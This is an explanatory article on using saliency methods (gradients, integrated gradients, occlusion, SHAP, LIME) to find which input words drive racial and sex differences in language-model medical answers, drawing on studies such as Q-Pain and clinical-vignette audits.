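# Saliency maps and attention analysis for finding which input words drive demographic differences in language-model outputs

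## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Saliency maps and attention analysis are two families of methods for tracing a language model's output back to the words of its input. When a medical AI model answers differently for patients who differ only in race or sex, auditors use these methods to look for the words in the prompt that caused the difference. A saliency method scores each input word by how much it contributed to the answer. Attention analysis examines the weights the model uses to combine information from different words. Researchers disagree about whether either method can identify the words responsible.

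In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) describe a 45-year-old patient who has fallen from a ladder. The right thigh is swollen and misshapen, and an X-ray shows a closed femur fracture, meaning a broken thigh bone that has not pierced the skin. The patient guards the leg and moans when anyone moves it. The heart rate is 112, the blood pressure is 136/84, and there are no known drug allergies. One line at the top of the prompt identifies the patient as a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. Young and Matthews had models rate the pain and choose a class of painkiller. The arithmetic is easier with a yes-or-no question: should the physician prescribe an opioid?

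Words such as "Black" and "woman" in that line are patient descriptors. All four versions describe the same fracture and contain no pronouns, so only the descriptors indicate the patient's race and gender. A demographic difference is a change in the model's output that occurs when only the patient's group changes.

### Tokens, probabilities and log-odds

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "woman" is usually one token, while a drug name may take several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each token's logit and divides the result by the sum of these values over the whole vocabulary. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends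 it to the text and repeats the calculation.

When a prompt asks for yes or no, an auditor can therefore stop at the first token of the answer and read off how probable each word was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 for the white woman with the fracture and 0.70 for the Black woman, and that "no" takes the rest. Auditors usually convert such figures to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

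| Patient (invented numbers) | P(yes) | P(no) | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.386 |
| Black woman | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.847 |

The demographic difference is 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539.

Converting to log-odds helps because probabilities bunch up near zero and one. A fall from 0.98 to 0.97 and a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 are both one percentage point, but the first increases refusals by half and the second by only 2%. In log-odds, the falls are 0.416 and 0.040. Log-odds also suit saliency methods, which need a single number to explain. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum over the vocabulary, so the log-odds equal the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", which is very close to what the model computes.

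In practice, some probability goes to tokens other than "yes" and "no". In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) therefore divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" before taking log-odds. They checked that the two words together had more than 99% of the probability on average. Their study covered 70 kinds of decision, most of them outside medicine. A group's "discrimination score" was its log-odds minus those for a 60-year-old white man. A score of zero means no difference, and a score of +1.0 means that if his probability of "yes" is 0.50, the group's is 0.73.

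If the model always gave its more probable answer, both patients in the invented example would get the opioid, and an auditor who only counted changed answers would find no difference. That happens with real models too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the person described in a professional biography was a professor or a nurse. Swapping a biography's gendered words to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. For the larger of their two models, the swaps changed the chosen answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than harmless rewording did.

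Auditors cannot always use log-odds. Yang and colleagues point out that some commercial models do not expose their logits, and that next-token probabilities mean little when the answer is a long free text. In these cases, auditors have to sample answers and compare them. They then need to know the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again. This rate can be high. Young and Matthews found that one small model changed its pain rating in about 35% of repeated pairs.

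### Counterfactual pairs and the Q-Pain vignettes

A counterfactual pair is two prompts that are identical except for the patient's group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) bases such tests on the fairness principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Two patients with the same fracture, vital signs and allergies are similar in everything that ought to matter.

Researchers applied the idea to physicians before they applied it to language models. In 2001, Weisse and colleagues gave doctors written pain cases, or vignettes, that varied the patient's race and gender. The results were hard to interpret because there were only three vignettes and different doctors saw different versions of each one. A language model, by contrast, can answer every version of every case.

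Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021) used this in *Q-Pain*. They chose pain because its assessment is partly subjective and clinicians have a record of treating it unequally. They cite a meta-analysis of emergency departments in which Black patients were almost 40% less likely than white patients to receive any painkiller for acute pain. A clinician with four years of medical experience wrote 55 vignettes across five settings, from post-operative pain to chronic cancer pain. Two other physicians reviewed a random selection and found the cases credible. Each vignette ends by asking whether the patient should get a particular opioid, at a low or a high dose, and why.

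The right answer is yes in 50 of the vignettes, regardless of who the patient is. Logé and colleagues chose this design because only a patient who needs treatment can be unjustly refused it, so the set cannot detect a model that overprescribes opioids to one group. The other five, where the answer is no, served only as worked examples placed before the real question.

The 50 open cases have blanks for the patient's name, race, gender and pronouns. Filling the blanks for four races and two genders gives eight patients per case, or 400 prompts. Logé and colleagues ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and recorded the probability of "no" at the start of each answer.

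GPT-3 gave "no" an average probability of 25.6% and never reached 50%, so its most probable answer would have been to treat every patient. The average probability of refusal still varied by group, from 24.8% for white men to 26.6% for Black women. Logé and colleagues describe this as a 7% higher likelihood of refusal, which is correct as a ratio, but the gap is 1.8 percentage points. In log-odds calculated from those averages, the gap is about 0.09, roughly a sixth of the invented difference in the fracture case.

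Comparing eight patient groups in pairs gives 28 comparisons, and with that many, some will look significant by chance. Logé and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Twelve of the 28 differences were significant for GPT-3 and seven for GPT-2. GPT-3 disadvantaged minority women, especially Black women, while GPT-2 mostly disadvantaged Asian men, whose probability of refusal was between 1.8 and 4.3 percentage points higher than that of Hispanic men. This difference between the models does not fit well with the idea that both had simply absorbed the same familiar prejudice from medical writing.

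Yang and colleagues later repeated the GPT-2 experiment and added a control. This time, five of the 28 comparisons remained significant after the correction, and Asian men again fared worst. For the control, the team reworded the vignettes without changing the patient, altering about as many tokens as the change of identity had. The rewording also significantly shifted the probability of refusal for four of the five significant comparisons, so some of what looked like racial bias in GPT-2 may be a reaction to any edit at all. The team did not run the control on GPT-3.

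Researchers have kept using the vignettes to test newer models. Logé, Ross and colleagues (2021) published the dataset on PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, and its page there lists 37 publications that cite it, the most recent from 2026. In one of the earlier uses, *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) of the University of Delaware tested eight newer models on the vignettes. They found no significant difference across the eight patient groups taken together, though some pairs of groups differed. Palmyra-Med, a model trained on medical text, favoured Hispanic women in chronic cancer pain, while Meditron, another medical model, was less likely to recommend medication for them in three other settings. With 28 pairs, five settings and eight models, a few results of this kind would turn up by chance at the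 5% threshold.

The 2021 findings are best read as historical, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 predate instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests and respond with care. Young and Matthews conclude that the Q-Pain result proves a model can learn such a disparity from text. It doesn't show that current systems have one, and recent audits, including theirs, find no reliable difference.

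### Three questions that audits run together

A Q-Pain prompt for a Black woman differs from the one for a white man in the first name, the race word, the gender word and every pronoun. Logé and colleagues could establish that these changes together shifted the probabilities, but their design could not isolate the word responsible. Calling the difference wrong also required a medical judgement, which was made when the vignettes were written. There are three separate questions here: whether the output differs between groups, which input words produced the difference, and whether the difference is unjustified.

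An auditor can establish that a difference exists by comparing outputs, without access to the model's internals, given enough cases and a sensible control for noise. The largest studies work this way. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes one by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups. This result leaves little doubt that the difference exists, but it doesn't explain how the models produced it.

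Finding the responsible words can be difficult even when a pair of notes differs in only one. If "Black" replaced "white" and the log-odds fell by 0.539, the replacement caused the fall, provided a neutral edit would not have done the same. But the descriptor may have acted by changing how the model interpreted other parts of the note, such as "moaning" or the missing history of drug use. Ordinary medical notes also seldom state race in the first line. They contain names, pronouns and remarks about an interpreter, any of which may suggest a group, and an auditor with one real note has no ready-made pair to compare. Saliency and attention are tools only for finding which words are responsible. Their value depends on faithfulness, meaning how far an explanation reflects what the model computed, as opposed to how convincing it looks.

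Whether a difference is unjustified depends on medicine, law and values, and cannot be determined from a token's saliency score. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were built on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups alike. They object that some differences are correct. For instance, United States law subjects men but not women to the military draft, and a model that treated the sexes alike on this point would be wrong. Similarly, the answer to a question about ovarian or prostate cancer ought to depend on the patient's sex. A high saliency score on "woman" would be reassuring in a question about ovarian cancer but alarming in the case of the broken femur, although the method does the same calculation in both.

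The judgement is easy in the fracture case, at least. Yang and colleagues state Q-Pain's premise that a pain prescription should not depend on the patient's race when all else is equal, and few clinicians would dispute it. The dispute is over how to find the words responsible for a difference in output, and there are three main views.

One view is that token scores expose bias that answers alone can hide, because a model can reach the correct clinical answer by biased reasoning, as *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports. Critics reply that the scores mislead. They can point to work by Méloux and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, in which other interpretability methods produced plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. A third view is that only interventions settle the matter. An intervention changes the prompt or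 a value inside the model and measures the effect on the output, as in the experiments on race-related neurons in *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) and on an internal feature for Black patients in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025).

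## How saliency methods score a patient descriptor

Saliency methods assume that the more a word matters to an answer, the more the answer should change when someone removes or alters that word. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, find this assumption in all the token-scoring methods they review. Perturbation-based methods edit the prompt and run the model again, while gradient-based methods use calculus to work out the effect of an extremely small change. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, note that the two families are closely related, because a gradient is the effect of a perturbation, relative to its size, as that size shrinks towards zero.

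Below, f is the number the method explains. In the fracture case, f is the log-odds of "yes" to the opioid, which were 1.386 for the white woman and 0.847 for the Black woman.

### Gradient and input times gradient

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. Gradient methods work on these embeddings because the numbers can change by small amounts, whereas there is no word a thousandth of the way from "Black" to "white".

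The gradient for a token is a list of slopes, one for each number in its embedding. Each slope is the rate at which f changes as that number increases and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation computes the slopes for every token in the prompt in a single pass from the model's output back to its input. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, turn a token's slopes into one score by adding up their absolute values, a total called the L1 norm. Because this score is never negative, it shows how sensitive the answer is to "Black" but not whether the word pushed the answer towards the opioid or away from it.

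Input times gradient restores the direction. It multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products:

score of token i = g(xᵢ) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the token's embedding and g(xᵢ) is its gradient. In an invented example, the embedding is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and the gradient is (0.2, 0.3, −0.1). Multiplying them element by element gives 0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, which add up to a score of −0.4. By this estimate, the word lowered the log-odds by 0.4. The L1 norm of the same gradient is 0.6, which doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the log-odds.

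The idea comes from linear models, where multiplying a coefficient by the value of its feature gives the feature's exact contribution. A language model is not linear, so the product only estimates how the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the method therefore implicitly compares the word with an all-zero embedding.

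The estimate can fail badly because the slope describes the function at only one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable, x, that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both gradient scores are zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

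### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect slopes along a whole route instead of at its end. The user first chooses a baseline, x′, which is an input that stands for the absence of whatever is under study. Integrated gradients then follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input x and averages the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

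The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average slope with respect to the i-th number along this path, and the term in front is the change in that number from baseline to input. A token's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding. In the one-variable example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

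The scores of all the inputs always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Users can check the arithmetic against this total, since a computer can only approximate the integral by adding up slopes at separate points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the total is off, the user should add points.

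"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. The paper acknowledges that no real prompt looks like that, but argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Its text experiments used a question classifier and a translation system, neither of which resembles a current language model.

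The meaning of the score also depends on the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, the score on "Black" is a share of the difference in output between this patient's note and no note. To compare the Black woman with the white woman, an auditor can use the white woman's prompt as the baseline if both prompts have the same number of tokens. Words that are the same in both prompts then score zero, and "Black" receives the whole demographic difference, −0.539. When only one word changes, an auditor can get the same number by subtracting one prompt's output from the other's. The method is more useful when several words change together, as in Q-Pain, because it divides the difference among the name, the race word, the gender word and the pronouns.

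Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, also measures differences from a reference input, but it sends them back through the network in a single pass, which takes much less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different DeepLIFT scores, so a score may reflect how the network is built rather than what it does.

### Occlusion

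Occlusion, also called feature ablation or erasure, is the simplest method to explain. Remove one token, run the model again and subtract:

score of token i = f(full prompt) − f(prompt without token i)

Suppose deleting "Black" from the fracture prompt, which leaves "a woman", gives log-odds of 1.200 (again invented). The score of "Black" is then 0.847 − 1.200 = −0.353. Scoring every token takes one run per token, plus one for the full prompt.

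Yin and Neubig remove a token by setting its embedding to zero, which requires access to the model's internals. An auditor without that access can delete the word or replace it with a neutral one. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, warn that removing words one at a time can miss interactions between them, a problem that Shapley values address.

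### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. For a prompt, the players are the words and the payout is the change in f. Imagine the words entering an empty prompt one at a time, in random order. Each word gets credit for the change in f at the moment it enters, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

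φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of words that excludes word i, where |S| is the number of words in S and n is the number in the prompt. The factorial fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S enter before i.

An exact calculation needs f for every possible subset of words, and a 60-word note has more than a billion billion subsets. Miglani and colleagues describe the usual approximation: draw some word orders at random, add the words one by one in each order, and average the change in f that each word produces. The estimate is unbiased but noisy if the user draws few orders.

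Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several such methods together under the name SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores plus a constant for the empty input must sum to the model's output. Absent features must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall.

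They also proposed a faster approximation, Kernel SHAP. It runs the model on many versions of the prompt with different words missing, then fits a linear regression that predicts f from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its score. The regression gives the most weight to versions that keep nearly all the words or almost none. In a ten-word prompt, a version with one word or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a version with five has a weight of 0.0014. With these weights, the regression recovers the Shapley values.

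SHAP needs a rule for handling missing words. Lundberg and Lee define the output with a word missing as the average over everything that word might have been, given the words that remain. In practice, they simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent. This assumption fits medical notes poorly, because "she" nearly determines whether a missing word was "man" or "woman".

LIME, introduced slightly earlier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also drops random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results, but it gives more weight to versions that resemble the original prompt. It keeps only the K strongest words, a number the user chooses, and sets the rest to zero. This makes the explanation easy to read but can mislead auditors. If K is ten and the descriptor is the eleventh strongest word, its reported score is zero. Lundberg and Lee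 add that the weights LIME gives these versions are a matter of judgement, so its scores need not sum to the output.

*Shapley in Context* (2026), which deals with financial text, argues that Shapley values measured against a baseline allow fair comparisons of a feature's importance across models, but it names the amount of computation as a notable limitation. Auditors can reduce the computation by scoring only Q-Pain's four kinds of blank and holding the clinical text fixed. An exact Shapley calculation comparing two patients then needs only 2⁴ = 16 prompts. Some of these prompts would be odd, such as one with a man's name followed by "she", and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that inputs unlike anything in the training data distort the scores.

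### Four methods, one function, two answers

These methods can disagree about a function small enough to check by hand. Let f(a, b) = min(1, a + b) be the model's support for the opioid, from 0 to 1, where a = 1 if the note records severe pain and b = 1 if the descriptor is present. Shrikumar and colleagues compute this function with a small network to show how scores fail when an output has reached its maximum.

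| Severe pain (a) | Descriptor (b) | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The patient in question has both, so the input is (1, 1).

Occlusion removes the descriptor and gives a score of f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0. The gradient is also 0, because the function is flat once a + b reaches 1, and here a + b is 2. Gradient times input is therefore 0 as well.

The Shapley value averages the descriptor's contribution over the two orders in which the descriptor and severe pain can be added. The descriptor contributes 0 when severe pain is added first, because severe pain has already raised f from 0 to 1, and it contributes 1 when it is added first. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5.

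Integrated gradients from (0, 0) follows the points (α, α), where f = min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to b is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance b moves, which is 1, gives b a score of 0.5.

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. Occlusion tests whether this patient, with this pain, would have been treated differently without the descriptor. She would not, because the pain was enough. The gradient measures whether weakening the descriptor slightly would matter, and it would not either. The Shapley value measures how much of the total rise from an empty note to this one is due to the descriptor. It is 0.5 because pain and the descriptor play identical roles in the function, so any division that treats them equally gives each half. Integrated gradients divides the same total, but increases both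 inputs together instead of adding them one at a time.

The choice matters for an audit. A score of 0 is right for a complaint brought by this patient, but it would be falsely reassuring as a description of the model, because a patient without severe pain gets the opioid if the descriptor is present and not otherwise. The score of 0.5 shows that the model can use the descriptor, but it doesn't mean that half of this patient's prescription depended on it. It also doesn't predict the descriptor's effect on the patient without severe pain, which is 1.

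Changing the baseline to (1, 0), the same patient in severe pain but without the descriptor, removes the disagreement. Then f is 1 along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so Shapley values and integrated gradients both give the descriptor 0. The disagreement came more from whether the note was compared with an empty note or with the same note without the descriptor than from the methods themselves.

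Shapley values and integrated gradients can also differ from each other. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input, and so determines the output, all along the path from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers consider preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective".

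### Choices that change the score

After choosing a method, an auditor still has to choose its settings, the most important of which is the target, the number that f stands for. The model's score for the word "yes", an obvious candidate, mixes the evidence for the many things a model has to get right to predict the next word, including that an answer is due at all. Yin and Neubig illustrate this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation usually gives the most credit to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb in "-ing".

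Their contrastive form asks why the model preferred one word to another. It subtracts the logit of the alternative before scoring:

score of token i = ∇(logit of target − logit of alternative) · xᵢ

When the alternative is "crying", the attribution shifts to "dog", and when it is "walking", the attribution shifts to "stop". For a yes-or-no question, the log-odds is the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no", so an auditor who explains the log-odds is already using the contrastive form.

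Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences where grammar determines which word should matter. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" determines the ending. Contrastive scores from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo identified the right words better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The advantage was generally larger when the decisive word was further from the prediction. That is useful for medical vignettes, where the descriptor often comes at the beginning and the question at the end. But grammar is much simpler than prescribing, so the result doesn't guarantee that the scores are right in a clinical case.

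Explaining the probability of "yes" instead of the log-odds shrinks the saliency scores when that probability is near zero or one. If "yes" and "no" account for all the probability, the slope of the probability of "yes", P, is P × (1 − P) times the slope of the log-odds. This multiplier is 0.25 when P is 0.50 and about 0.02 when P is 0.98. The same influence on the log-odds therefore produces a score about 13 times smaller for a patient whom the model is almost certain to treat than for one with a probability of 0.50.

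For longer answers, Captum, the software library that Miglani and colleagues describe, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a chosen response. If the user does not choose one, Captum uses the model's most likely response. In a counterfactual pair, that response may be "yes" for one patient and "no" for the other. The two sets of scores then explain different answers, so comparing them is meaningless. Auditors can avoid this by giving both prompts the same target response.

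The auditor next chooses a baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues suggest doing by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" In the fracture case, deleting "Black" gave a score of −0.353. Deleting "white" from the other prompt leaves the same text, with log-odds of 1.200, so "white" scores 1.386 − 1.200 = 0.186. Replacing "Black" with "white" gives −0.539, which equals −0.353 − 0.186. But an auditor who drops the signs and compares 0.353 with 0.186 gets a gap of 0.167, which doesn't correspond to any difference in how the model treats the two women.

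Miglani and colleagues recommend replacing a detail with one that fits the sentence, such as one city with another, so that the model doesn't have to process broken text. In a non-clinical example, they asked a model to continue a description of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and used Shapley sampling to score the details. The name "Dave" scored +0.47 for "golfing" and −0.45 for "cooking", and "His" also scored positive for golfing and negative for cooking. The city had a larger effect on golfing, at +1.08. Captum can also compare a name with a random selection of common first names, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary replacement.

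Gradient methods produce one number for every entry in a word's embedding, so these numbers must be combined into a single score. Suppose that the products for a four-number embedding are 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.5. Their sum and mean are both 0, which indicates that the effects cancel out. Their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, is 1.01, which indicates that the output is sensitive to this word in some respect. Only the sum preserves completeness. The L2 norm discards direction, so it cannot show which group the model favours. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, a study of hate-speech detection, tested the signed and L2 versions of several methods and found that the choice greatly affected how well they detected bias.

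A descriptor may be longer than one token; "African American" has at least two. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the signed scores of the pieces can be added, and the total is the descriptor's share of the difference. For occlusion, the pieces should be removed together. For example, if f = min(1, a + b), where a and b are 1 when their half of the descriptor is present and 0 when it is removed, then removing either half changes nothing, but removing both takes f from 1 to 0. Adding L2 norms is risky because they are never negative, so a longer descriptor tends to get a higher total just by having more pieces. Captum lets users treat a group of words as one unit, which Miglani and colleagues suggest for details that go together, such as a name and a pronoun.

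### Access, tools and running costs

Gradient methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, require access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Auditors can therefore use them only if the weights are openly available or the developer cooperates. Occlusion, Shapley sampling, Kernel SHAP and LIME require only a way to submit prompts and read the results.

If the interface does not report probabilities, the auditor has to estimate them by sampling many answers to each prompt. With 100 answers per prompt, the auditor cannot distinguish a 0.80 chance of "yes" from a 0.70 chance with reasonable confidence, because the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. With 400 answers, it is about 3.3 times. At that rate, occlusion on a 60-token note takes 61 × 400 = 24,400 answers for a single patient, so it makes sense to test only the descriptor and a few comparison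 words.

Several free libraries compute saliency scores. Captum, from Meta AI, has supported generative language models since version 0.7. Interpreto, a newer library by Poché and colleagues, offers ten scoring methods for models in the Hugging Face format, a common standard for open models. Poché and colleagues also list Inseq and SHAP as options for generated text, whereas Ferret handles only classification. Interpreto's defaults suit an audit fairly well because it scores whole words and explains logits rather than probabilities. By default, it also multiplies gradients by the input, so a user who wants plain gradients has to switch that off.

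Poché and colleagues put the typical cost of an explanation at 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, which takes seconds. Wang and colleagues measured it on Qwen3-4B, a fairly small open model with four billion parameters, using online comments about race and a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory:

| Method | Needs weights? | Seconds per comment | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
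| Gradient | Yes | 0.24 | 19.6 |
| Input times gradient | Yes | 0.24 | 19.6 |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | 0.32 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 1.78 | 101.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | No | 1.37 | 20.0 |
| Occlusion | No | 4.20 | 15.6 |

Integrated gradients needed two processors. Occlusion was the slowest because it runs the model once per token, while Kernel SHAP uses however many samples the user requests. At these rates, the 400 prompts of Q-Pain would take about a minute and a half with gradients and 28 minutes with occlusion. Both would take longer if the vignettes are longer than the comments, but neither time is a serious obstacle. *ABLE* (2026), which uses saliency scores to compare language models, uses input times gradient partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per example.

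### How to run an audit

Balkır and colleagues found in 2022 that the few studies applying these methods to bias in language software mostly explained a handful of examples as illustrations. A single heatmap is weak evidence, even if it is striking, so an audit needs to compute the reliance score (the saliency score on the patient descriptor) for many counterfactual pairs and compare the distributions.

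1. Write the pairs and keep them short. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a password in irrelevant text, asked Llama-2-7B for it and checked where seven saliency methods placed their scores. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the total fell on irrelevant words, often "the", "of" or punctuation. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than spreading the score evenly.

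2. Choose the method, target, baseline and way of combining numbers before looking at any results, and use the same settings for every group. Otherwise it is too easy to keep trying combinations until a difference appears, or until it goes away.

3. Run each pair without any saliency method and record how much the output changes. Wang and colleagues measure individual unfairness as the probability of the predicted answer minus its average probability when other groups take the place of the original one, ignoring the sign. If "yes" has a probability of 0.80 for the white woman and 0.70 for the Black woman, the result is 0.10. With three or more groups, the average can hide differences. Alternatives of 0.70 and 0.90 average 0.80, which gives an individual unfairness of zero, so the separate figures are worth keeping.

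4. Calculate the reliance score for every prompt. Where a text contains several descriptors, Wang and colleagues take the one with the largest absolute score and keep its sign. They also tried the sum and the average, with similar outcomes.

5. Compare the groups case by case, since each pair describes the same patient apart from the descriptor. Look at the whole distribution as well as the mean. Scores of −0.4 in half the cases and +0.4 in the other half average zero, yet the model is relying on the descriptor in all of them. Score a harmless detail too, such as which leg is broken, to learn how large a score an irrelevant word receives. With many groups, correct for the number of comparisons, as Logé and colleagues did.

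In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, a study outside medicine, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) took sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words and explained the model's prediction for each sentence. They then tested whether the quality of the explanations was distributed differently for the male and female sentences, and found that it was. The same procedure works for reliance scores.

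The output changes from step 3 are a check on the scores from step 4. Wang and colleagues calculate the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness separately for each group and each predicted answer. If the correlation is high, the method gives its largest scores to the cases where changing the patient's group changes the output. If it is near zero, a difference in reliance between groups is weak evidence of biased treatment, even if it looks clear on a heatmap.

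## The case for saliency as a detector of demographic bias

Supporters of saliency argue that if a model is less likely to recommend an opioid for a Black woman with a fracture because she is Black, it must have used the word "Black" in its calculation. A large saliency score on that word should therefore reveal the bias in that one patient's prompt. Nobody would have to write a second version of the case or run enough cases for a reliable average.

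Supporters also expect saliency to catch bias that, as in the fracture example, leaves the chosen answer unchanged.

Wang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that support this reasoning. Muntasir and Noor used LIME on a biased detector of sexist language and found that the detector relied on gendered words. Meng and colleagues found that, in a medical dataset, features with higher importance scores were associated with larger disparities in a model's performance.

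### Small accuracy gaps and large scores in clinical cases

*How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, by Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, is the clinical study closest to this argument. They took cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a series of difficult cases in the Journal of the American Medical Association, each with four answer options. They excluded cases about pregnancy and women's health, and any that already stated an ethnicity. They then rewrote 72 cases with every combination of patient gender (male, female or unstated) and ethnicity (Asian, Black or white), which gave 720 prompts including the originals. They had three OpenAI models answer the prompts and used SHAP to score the words in them.

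| Model | Correct, Asian | Correct, Black | Correct, white | SHAP, "black" | SHAP, "white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.9% | 50.0% | 49.1% | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 67.1% | 71.3% | −0.53 | +0.74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.8% | 70.4% | 71.3% | −0.60 | −0.32 |

The accuracy gaps are small. Out of 216 prompts for each group, GPT-4 Turbo answered 152 correctly for Black patients and 154 for white patients. Yet "black" had the largest score of any word for that model, and "white" had the largest for GPT-4o. Benkirane and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy can look balanced while its reasoning is biased.

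They also write that "white" moved from −0.45 to 0.74 for GPT-4o once the prompts included ethnicity. But their appendix gives the −0.45 to GPT-3.5 in the same experiment, so the figures appear to compare two models rather than measure a change in GPT-4o.

### What the SHAP values explained

These scores come from a separate predictor, not from inside GPT-4o. Benkirane and colleagues used the words of each prompt as input features and whether GPT-4o answered correctly as the output. In effect, the predictor guessed from a prompt's words whether GPT-4o had answered correctly, and SHAP explained those guesses. A score of 0.74 for "white" means that the predictor became more confident of a correct answer when the prompt contained "white". Their description of the method omits the type of predictor and the unit of the scores.

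Small accuracy gaps between groups and large scores for the demographic descriptors can both be correct in such an analysis. GPT-4o presumably gets some easy cases right and some hard ones wrong whichever descriptor is used. If a predictor recognises those cases from their clinical words, it has only the few answers that vary left to explain, and the descriptors may matter a great deal for those. The scores for GPT-4o also rank the groups in the same order as the accuracy figures, with white patients first and Black patients last, but they add no information about that order. Because every case appeared with every descriptor, an auditor could compare the answers directly.

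Other scores in the same analysis are hard to interpret as bias for or against a group. For GPT-4o, "boy" scored +0.50 and "man" −0.32, while for GPT-3.5 "boy" scored −0.45 and "man" +0.33. Both words describe male patients, but one refers to children and the other to adults. Since this set of cases came from paediatrics and oncology, the scores may reflect which speciality each model performed better in.

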